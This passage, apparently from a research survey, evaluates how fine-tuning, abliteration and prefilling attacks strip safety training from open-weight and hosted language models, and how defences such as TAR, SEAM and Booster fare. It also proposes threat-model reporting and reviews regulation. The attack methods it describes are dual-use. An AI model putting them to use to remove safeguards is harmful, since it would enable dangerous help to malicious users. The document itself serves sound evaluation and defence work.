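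Low scores for small models can mislead too. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Larger size did not protect models in a shorter search of 30 trials, in which LoRA training on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93.

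The scores depend on the judge. The main results use GPT-4o-mini with the StrongREJECT rubric, which gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average of 0.85 after malicious attacks. A smaller model trained to imitate the rubric gave 0.76. TamperBench also uses the same harmful prompts to choose the worst trial and to score it, which may slightly overstate how well the attack works. Scoring the chosen model again on new prompts would avoid this.

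### Defences under the full search

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened and published. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Hossain and colleagues named one of these defences, Triplet, as a leading method. CRL, as they call it in the revised version, trains the model to represent harmful prompts so similarly that it can't give detailed answers to any of them. In the revised results, CRL reduced the damage after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but its worst-case score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues dropped the praise from the abstract, where they now write that current defences largely fail.

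TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the best result of the five. But before any attack, the hardened model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. When a judge model graded the full answers, TAR's score rose to 24%.

This exposes a weakness in the 10% limit. TamperBench measures capability loss from the defended model's own starting point, so an attacked TAR model could stay within the limit while scoring about 16% on a test where random guessing scores about 10%. Such a model may pose little danger even if its harmfulness score is high. When comparing defences, a tester should measure capability against the undefended model and count the losses from the defence and the attack separately.

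The researchers also applied seven alignment-stage defences themselves to three models, with the settings recommended in the original papers.

| Defence | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | RSN-Tune showed no clear benefit even with its developers' own code |
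| TAR | 0.79, compared with 0.85 undefended, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No effect on the other two models |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | At least 0.70 on the two Llama models | MMLU-Pro fell from 38–46% to 7–9% on those models before any attack |

The implementation may have caused some of these failures. CTRL rewrites its training data to make it safer, but ordinary training on the same data without the rewriting damaged the model just as badly, so the problem was probably the data or settings. RSN-Tune is meant to prevent accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, so its failure under malicious attack doesn't show that it fails at that purpose.

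In a further experiment, how well a defence performed depended heavily on the assumed attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited the LoRA attack to at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, searched for the defence settings that worked best against it, and then let the attacker search again. For Booster on Qwen3-8B, the better settings cut the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, every version of both defences they tried, Booster and a variant of TAR, still scored 0.82 or higher.

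A provider could reasonably use the tuned Booster if it limited customers to 64 steps in total and reliably screened out most harmful data. It would also have to test the defence on its own models, since the improvement on Llama-3-8B was much smaller (from 0.56 to 0.41). The developer of a released model can't control the number of steps or the data, so for open weights the relevant score is 0.82 or more.

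The search should also cover the attacker's data. In separate LoRA attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70, while changing the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) made no difference.

### Tampering without training

Kuo and colleagues attacked TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning, using abliteration and prefilling, which starts the model's answer with a few compliant words.

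For abliteration, the researchers made 96 edited versions of each defended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model and counted a request as answered if any version complied. They also measured what a single edited version could do. These are the shares of harmful BeaverTails requests that succeeded:

| Defence | Before tampering | Any of 96 versions | One version chosen at random | One version chosen on separate test requests |
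|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 4% | 58% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 5% | 6% |

The 96-version figure describes an attacker who tries each request on many edited models, and it also gives the automatic judge 96 chances to make a mistake. The last column is closer to the threat from someone who uploads one stripped model for others to download. By that measure, SEAM failed badly and TAR held up well on these requests. TAR did worse on other benchmarks, and the paper reports both 33% and 77% for it on one of them, HarmBench, so its resistance is uncertain. Both defences also tended to make the models worse at following harmless instructions.

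Testers should try combinations of methods, because methods that do little separately may work together. On a three-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, prefilling alone succeeded on 20% of requests and abliteration alone on 41%, but the two together succeeded on 80%.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found similar weaknesses in three other open models, including SafeLM-1.7B, which had safety built into its pre-training, and one with a self-destruct defence. Harmful answers increased substantially when the researchers manipulated the prompts or the internal representations. The study recommends testing models at the level of prompts, representations and weights before release, which seems sensible because the first two kinds of test require few resources.

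### Following the model through an attack

A test that measures a model only before and after an attack misses what happens in between. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tune each model for 500 steps and test it every 100. At step t they multiply safety S by capability C, then add up the results over the T steps of the attack:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

They call this the tamper resistance integral. S is the model's error rate on biosecurity questions from WMDP, and C is its average accuracy on three general tests. The reported values all lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack.

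Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout an attack, but safety falls from 0.75 to 0.30 at step 400 in one and at step 50 in the other. Both start and end the attack in the same state, so a before-and-after test can't distinguish them. Their average scores over the attack do differ, at about 0.40 and 0.21 respectively.

Among the eleven models tested, the highest score was 0.358, for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, and the lowest was 0.145, for Llama 3 8B with TAR (the paper's text gives 0.161). TAR's average safety was 0.917, so the model answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly. That is far below chance, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers. Its capability score of 0.144 also suggests this.

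The ranking is less useful than the method. Phi-3-Mini came first without any tamper defence, and most of the other models had no dangerous knowledge removed either, so models score well largely by being good at general tests and poor at biology. The highest-scoring defended model, a Llama 3 with latent adversarial training (which disturbs the model's internal states during training), scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for the undefended reference. This 0.005 lead is no evidence that the defence works, because the reference was a different model, Llama 3.1, and changing the batch size alone moved the reference's score by 0.022.

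An average over the attack is also a poor measure of the risk from some attackers. Someone who holds the weights can save every checkpoint and use the worst one, so they need only one that is both harmful and capable. For open weights, the tester should report the earliest step at which the model becomes both harmful and capable, and the highest level of harmfulness it reaches. For a hosted service, the tester can use the same measurements, but only on checkpoints that a customer can select within the provider's training limit.

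### Testing for dangerous capability

The refusal tests above show whether a tampered model will try to help with harmful requests. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much dangerous help the model could give after an expert had trained it to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which covered biology and cybersecurity.

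They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. First they used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained the model further in each field, with a web browser for biology tasks and a computer terminal for hacking tasks.

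One biology test shows why developers need to measure refusals and capability separately. The released model scored zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the malicious training, it scored above the human expert baseline. A developer who tested only the released version could have mistaken its refusals for a lack of capability.

The overall biology results were less alarming. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model then available only as a hosted service, on three of four internal tests and beat it by one point on the fourth. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

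In cybersecurity, gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable programs. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching through downloaded code could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

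OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI did not give the other open models the same malicious training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone, since small increases in danger from a series of releases could add up to a large one. They also did no further pre-training on biology and used fairly simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might draw more capability from the model.

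METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the experiment's method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One was to train on tasks more like the protocol test, where the model was weakest. METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to them.

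METR points out that OpenAI's threat model omits a biology start-up that has more resources than the assumed attacker, retrains the model for its own work, and publishes the result. The start-up would be a cooperative user, but its model could be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested.

At least one later release has reported a similar test. Before publishing its Inkling models in 2026, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks, and found them comparable to existing open models. Thinking Machines describes training the models not to refuse but mentions no extra training in the dangerous subjects, so its test seems to have been milder than OpenAI's. It also gives no scores or attack budget.

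Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. The company had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities, and according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In November, Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI published guidance on open releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step, and recommends that testers also try editing, pruning, compressing and merging models. Its description of the GLM-5.3 release mentions safety evaluations by selected partners, but not whether anyone fine-tuned the model to make it more dangerous.

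Developers who do run such tests have no agreed standard to follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing the worst case for open weights requires malicious fine-tuning, but that how to estimate it rigorously remains unclear. OpenAI's million-dollar attacker and TamperBench's 40 trials are two early attempts, and a model could pass one test and fail the other.

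## Writing down the threat model an evaluation assumes

Li and colleagues conclude in their survey that studies of fine-tuning security make very different assumptions about attackers and defenders, and that these assumptions determine whether the methods are comparable. Researchers could avoid much of the confusion by briefly stating the threat model beside each result.

### Nine fields on half a page

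| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Setting | Hosted fine-tuning, open weights or something in between; the service and date; the starting model and whether it had safety training |
| Final weights | Who holds the fine-tuned weights, and whether anyone can download them later |
| User and goal | Cooperative or malicious, and what a malicious user wants |
| Control points | Which decisions the user makes and which the defender makes |
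| Data | What examples each side has, whether they overlap, and how much of the user's data the defender may see |
| Budget | Examples, training steps, money and number of tries |
| Last move | Who can still act after seeing what the other side did, and what the attacker knows about the defence |
| Success | The measure, judge and threshold for harm, and how much capability the model may lose |
| Out of scope | Which attacks the test left out, and why |

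If a paper leaves out the setting, readers tend to assume the one they know best. "Fine-tuning as a service" could mean Google's Gemini tuning or Tinker, which give users very different amounts of control. The starting model belongs in the setting field too, because Li and colleagues warn that the same attack or defence may work very differently on a base model and on one with safety training.

The weights field shows when a provider's protection ends. Without it, a reader could apply a result from hosted fine-tuning to a model that the customer has already downloaded.

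The user's goal determines what an evaluation should test for. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker may want more than a general loss of refusals, such as a model that misbehaves only when given a secret trigger, or bad behaviour that survives later training and repair. A test that counts harmful answers to ordinary questions would miss a secret trigger, and a reader who doesn't know the goal could be falsely reassured by a low count.

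If a threat model leaves out the control points, readers can't tell how much the attacker can learn. Li and colleagues distinguish someone who slips bad examples into another person's dataset from a customer of a fine-tuning service. Both act through the training data, but the customer can query the finished model and adjust the next upload. Of their other two kinds of attacker, one can edit the weights directly, and the other can publish a poisoned LoRA file and wait for others to merge it into their models.

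If the data field is missing, a reader can't tell whether the defender developed the defence using the attacker's examples. A claim of resistance also means little without a stated attack budget, since even an undefended model might withstand a single weight update.

Researchers often pick an attack, tune the defence against it and report the outcome. This mistakenly gives the defender the last move, which the attacker will have once the weights are public.

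A harmfulness rate also needs a definition of success. A company worried about embarrassing output may accept a 5% rate, but that rate is a poor result if the harmful answers include working instructions for a weapon.

A written threat model should give a reason for each attack it excludes. A provider that trains on its own machines can fairly exclude changes to the training objective, because customers can't make them. If nothing prevents an attack but the researchers didn't try it, they should list it as untested so that readers don't assume it is impossible.

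### Five published threat models

Comparing the threat models of five defences shows which fields researchers tend to leave out. *Antibody*, Surgery (Liu and colleagues) and *Safety Anchor* all change a hosted training run. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang and colleagues) locks a small part of a released model, and Han and Takahashi patch models that strangers have fine-tuned. The table covers the passages that set out each threat model. The entries for the last move are inferences because the papers don't specify it.

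| Field | *Antibody* | Liu and colleagues | *Safety Anchor* | Huang and colleagues | Han and Takahashi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Hosted | Hosted | Hosted | Release with a small locked part | Company deploying a public fine-tuned model |
| Final weights | Unclear | Provider | Not stated | User, except for control of the locked part | Company; its users get chat or tool access |
| User and goal | Customer, malicious or careless | Customer whose data may be harmful | Attacker who wants compliance | Attacker who wants a harmful, capable model | End user who wants harmful help |
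| User controls | Dataset | Dataset | Dataset, and apparently the training | All training of the open part | Prompts |
| Defender's data | Refusals and harmful answers, different from the customer's | Refusals and harmful answers from public sources | Harmful questions, different from the attacker's | Examples that include the attacker's | The original model and benchmark prompts |
| Budget | No figure | No figure | No figure | One 80 GB processor, about 100 harmful examples | Fixed test prompts |
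| Last move | Provider, until it hands over the model | Provider | Provider, if it keeps the model | Attacker | End user, though the company can withdraw the model |
| Success | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | Every harmful request answered, ability kept | Recovery of lost scores on four measures |
| Out of scope | Nothing listed | Nothing listed | Nothing listed | Removing or retraining the locked part; larger budgets | Access to weights; optimized jailbreaks |

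*Antibody* leaves the most important field unclear, which is who holds the weights after fine-tuning. The provider fully controls the training, and the model is then "released to the user for their usage", which could mean that users download the model or only that they can access it. OpenAI, one of the paper's two examples of such a provider, does not give users the weights of the models they fine-tune through its service. Liu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by stating in one sentence that the finished model is hosted on the provider's infrastructure and that users access it through an API (an interface for programs). They conclude that the provider is fully responsible for the model's safety.

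In the threat model of *Safety Anchor*, the attacker fine-tunes the model by minimizing the ordinary training loss, which omits the penalty that the defence depends on. But the results make sense only if the provider runs the training and the attacker supplies the data, as in the other two hosted papers.

The papers on hosted fine-tuning also differ on whether the provider may see the customer's data. *Safety Anchor* assumes it may not, although its training program has to process the data, while *Antibody*'s program scores every example. Liu and colleagues set no such limit, but they assume that harmful and harmless examples can't be separated. This assumption is cautious because a working filter would make the defender's job easier. However, it leaves open how much Surgery would add for a provider that already filters. A good data field would state separately what employees may read, what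 a program may process and what the provider may store.

None of the three passages on hosted fine-tuning gives the attacker's budget in numbers, so readers have to infer it from the experiments. In *Safety Anchor*, for example, the main attack trained for 20 epochs on up to 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The passages also don't mention how many jobs a customer may run or whether the customer knows which defence the provider uses.

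Huang and colleagues are more precise about the attacker's resources, and they state that they tested only supervised fine-tuning. Their definition of a successful attack is odd, though, because it requires the model to answer every harmful request in the attacker's dataset after refusing them all before. Taken literally, the attack that left an undefended Llama answering 74% of requests would count as a failure. Their experiments sensibly report rates instead of applying this all-or-nothing definition.

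Han and Takahashi exclude attackers who have the deployed model's weights, which is fair because end users get only a chat or tool interface. They also exclude optimized jailbreaks, which are prompts that software refines until the model complies, but these attacks are possible in their setting. PAIR, one of the tools they name, needs only ordinary chat access, and an attacker could practise on a downloaded copy of the public model. A company using the patch should therefore test it against such prompts. Han and Takahashi also took their test prompts from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to build the patch, so their results are weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar kinds of request.

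### One result in two settings

Suppose a team tests a method that freezes the layers most important to refusals. It fine-tunes an eight-billion-parameter chat model 20 times with those layers frozen and 20 times without freezing, varying the learning rate. Each run trains for three epochs on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. The model gives harmful answers to 9% of 500 test questions in the worst run with freezing and 41% in the worst run without it. General accuracy stays within two points of the original in both. These figures are invented, and they make freezing look more effective than it was in the 2024 experiment, where refusals collapsed with nearly half the weights frozen.

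| Field | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Supervised fine-tuning of a safety-trained chat model | The same model, published for download |
| Final weights | Provider; no download | User |
| User and goal | Malicious customer who wants a capable model that complies | Malicious user who wants the same |
| Control points | Customer: data and learning rate, within the tested range. Provider: everything else, including which layers train | User: everything |
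| Data | Customer: 900 harmless and 100 harmful examples. Provider: separate questions for locating the layers | User: anything. Developer: the same separate questions, and no access to the user's data |
| Budget | 20 jobs of 1,000 examples, three epochs each | At least the same 20 runs |
| Last move | Provider, which can refuse to serve the model | User, who knows about the method |
| Success | More than 10% harmful answers, with accuracy within two points of the original | The same |
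| Out of scope | Choosing which layers train, which the customer cannot do. Untested: secret triggers, more than 10% harmful data | Nothing the user can do. Untested: other data, longer training, editing the weights |

The strongest conclusion for the hosted service is that when the provider froze these layers, no more than 9% of answers were harmful after any of 20 fine-tuning jobs with 10% harmful data, compared with up to 41% without freezing. The provider could use that result to decide whether to adopt the method, as long as it also limits customers to the tested range of learning rates.

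For open weights, the conclusion should read "Freezing does not protect this model from a malicious user, who can get harmful answers to at least 41% of the test questions." The 41% comes from the runs without freezing, which anyone with the weights can repeat. It is a minimum because a real attacker could use only harmful examples, train for longer or edit the weights directly.

The same runs are more encouraging about cooperative users. Someone who downloads the model, voluntarily freezes the same layers and trains on data that accidentally include up to 10% harmful examples would probably preserve more of the model's safety than someone who trains every layer. The team would need further runs on clean data before recommending the method to users whose data contain nothing harmful. If the developer found a way to enforce the freezing after release, that would be a third setting and need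 its own column.

### Common misstatements

These examples use the invented results above where they need a figure.

| Misstatement | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|
| "The method makes the model tamper-resistant." | "The method kept harmful answers to 9% while the provider ran the training. A user who holds the weights can leave it out." |
| "The method is useless because anyone can unfreeze the layers." | "The method cannot stop a malicious user who holds the weights, but its developers proposed it for hosted services." |
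| "In the worst case, 9% of answers were harmful." | "The highest rate in 20 runs was 9%, with one kind of dataset and a limited range of learning rates." |
| "The defence withstands fine-tuning." | "The defence kept harmful answers below 10% for 375 steps at a batch size of eight." |
| "The provider has no access to customer data." | "No employee reads the data, but the training program processes every example." |
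| "Researchers broke the provider's safeguards." | "Researchers broke one defence on their own copy of the model, without the provider's upload check or deployment gate." |

Tamper resistance means holding up against someone with full access to the weights, so a hosted test can't measure it. "The worst result we found" is accurate, but "worst case" is risky even after a thorough search, because TamperBench's 40 trials identify only the worst of those 40.

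Critics can also be unfair when they fault a defence for failing in a setting its developers never claimed to cover. Their criticism is more justified when a paper's claims go beyond its threat model. For example, Huang and colleagues present their removable lock as protection that doesn't rely on the cooperation of people who download the model.

### What outside assessors ask for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). One of the index's 37 indicators, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", covers whether companies have "protections that prevent fine-tuning from disabling important safety mechanisms or filters". The wording doesn't specify an attacker, a budget or a setting.

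To apply the indicator in the Winter 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute staff recorded which weights each of eight companies had made public and, for some companies, which models customers could fine-tune. They noted "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven companies that had released weights. For Anthropic's and Google's hosted fine-tuning, they noted that safety mitigations were in place but didn't include any measure of how well they worked. For OpenAI's hosted service, they listed the tunable models and mentioned no mitigations, although OpenAI tests fine-tuned models before customers can use them.

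A single indicator therefore combines two threat models. A company that publishes no weights avoids the note about tamper resistance whether or not its hosted safeguards are any good. The indicator is defensible as a measure of exposure, but it doesn't compare defences. Readers also can't tell how much it affected a company's grade, because the expert reviewers grade indicators in groups and decide for themselves how much each one counts. The index would be more useful to someone choosing a method if it graded hosted fine-tuning and released weights separately.

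The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes much closer to asking for a threat model. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed these rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. A small company that fine-tunes Llama for customers would probably not be among them.

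Measure 5.1 of the Code calls for safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Companies must choose them "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The Code doesn't define "sufficiently", but it lets a company proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable. For open weights, the sensible reading is that a company should show the risk would be acceptable even if someone removed the model's refusals, unless it has good evidence that the refusals would withstand attempts to remove them.

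Other parts of the Code correspond to particular fields of the statement. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one way to draw them out. They must also test safety measures under attack and consider how likely those measures are to become less effective. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the company must compare two levels of risk: the risk with its safety measures in place, and the risk when evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. The Code uses the term "risk modelling" for what most researchers call threat modelling.

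The Code defines attackers who steal weights far more precisely than attackers who fine-tune them. Companies must name the attackers their security should withstand, and the glossary defines one kind as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start with no access to the company. The Code has no such definition for someone who fine-tunes a model, so each company can choose which attacker its evaluation assumes. A company could use the same format and specify, for example, two machine-learning engineers with three months, €50,000 and a published description of the defence.

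The report must also set out foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for going ahead would no longer hold. A list of such conditions would be useful in any threat-model statement. For a hosted service that relies on freezing layers, one condition would be a decision to let customers download their models. For an open release, it might be the publication of an attack that takes fewer resources.

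According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An order to reduce risks could come too late for an open model that people have already downloaded.
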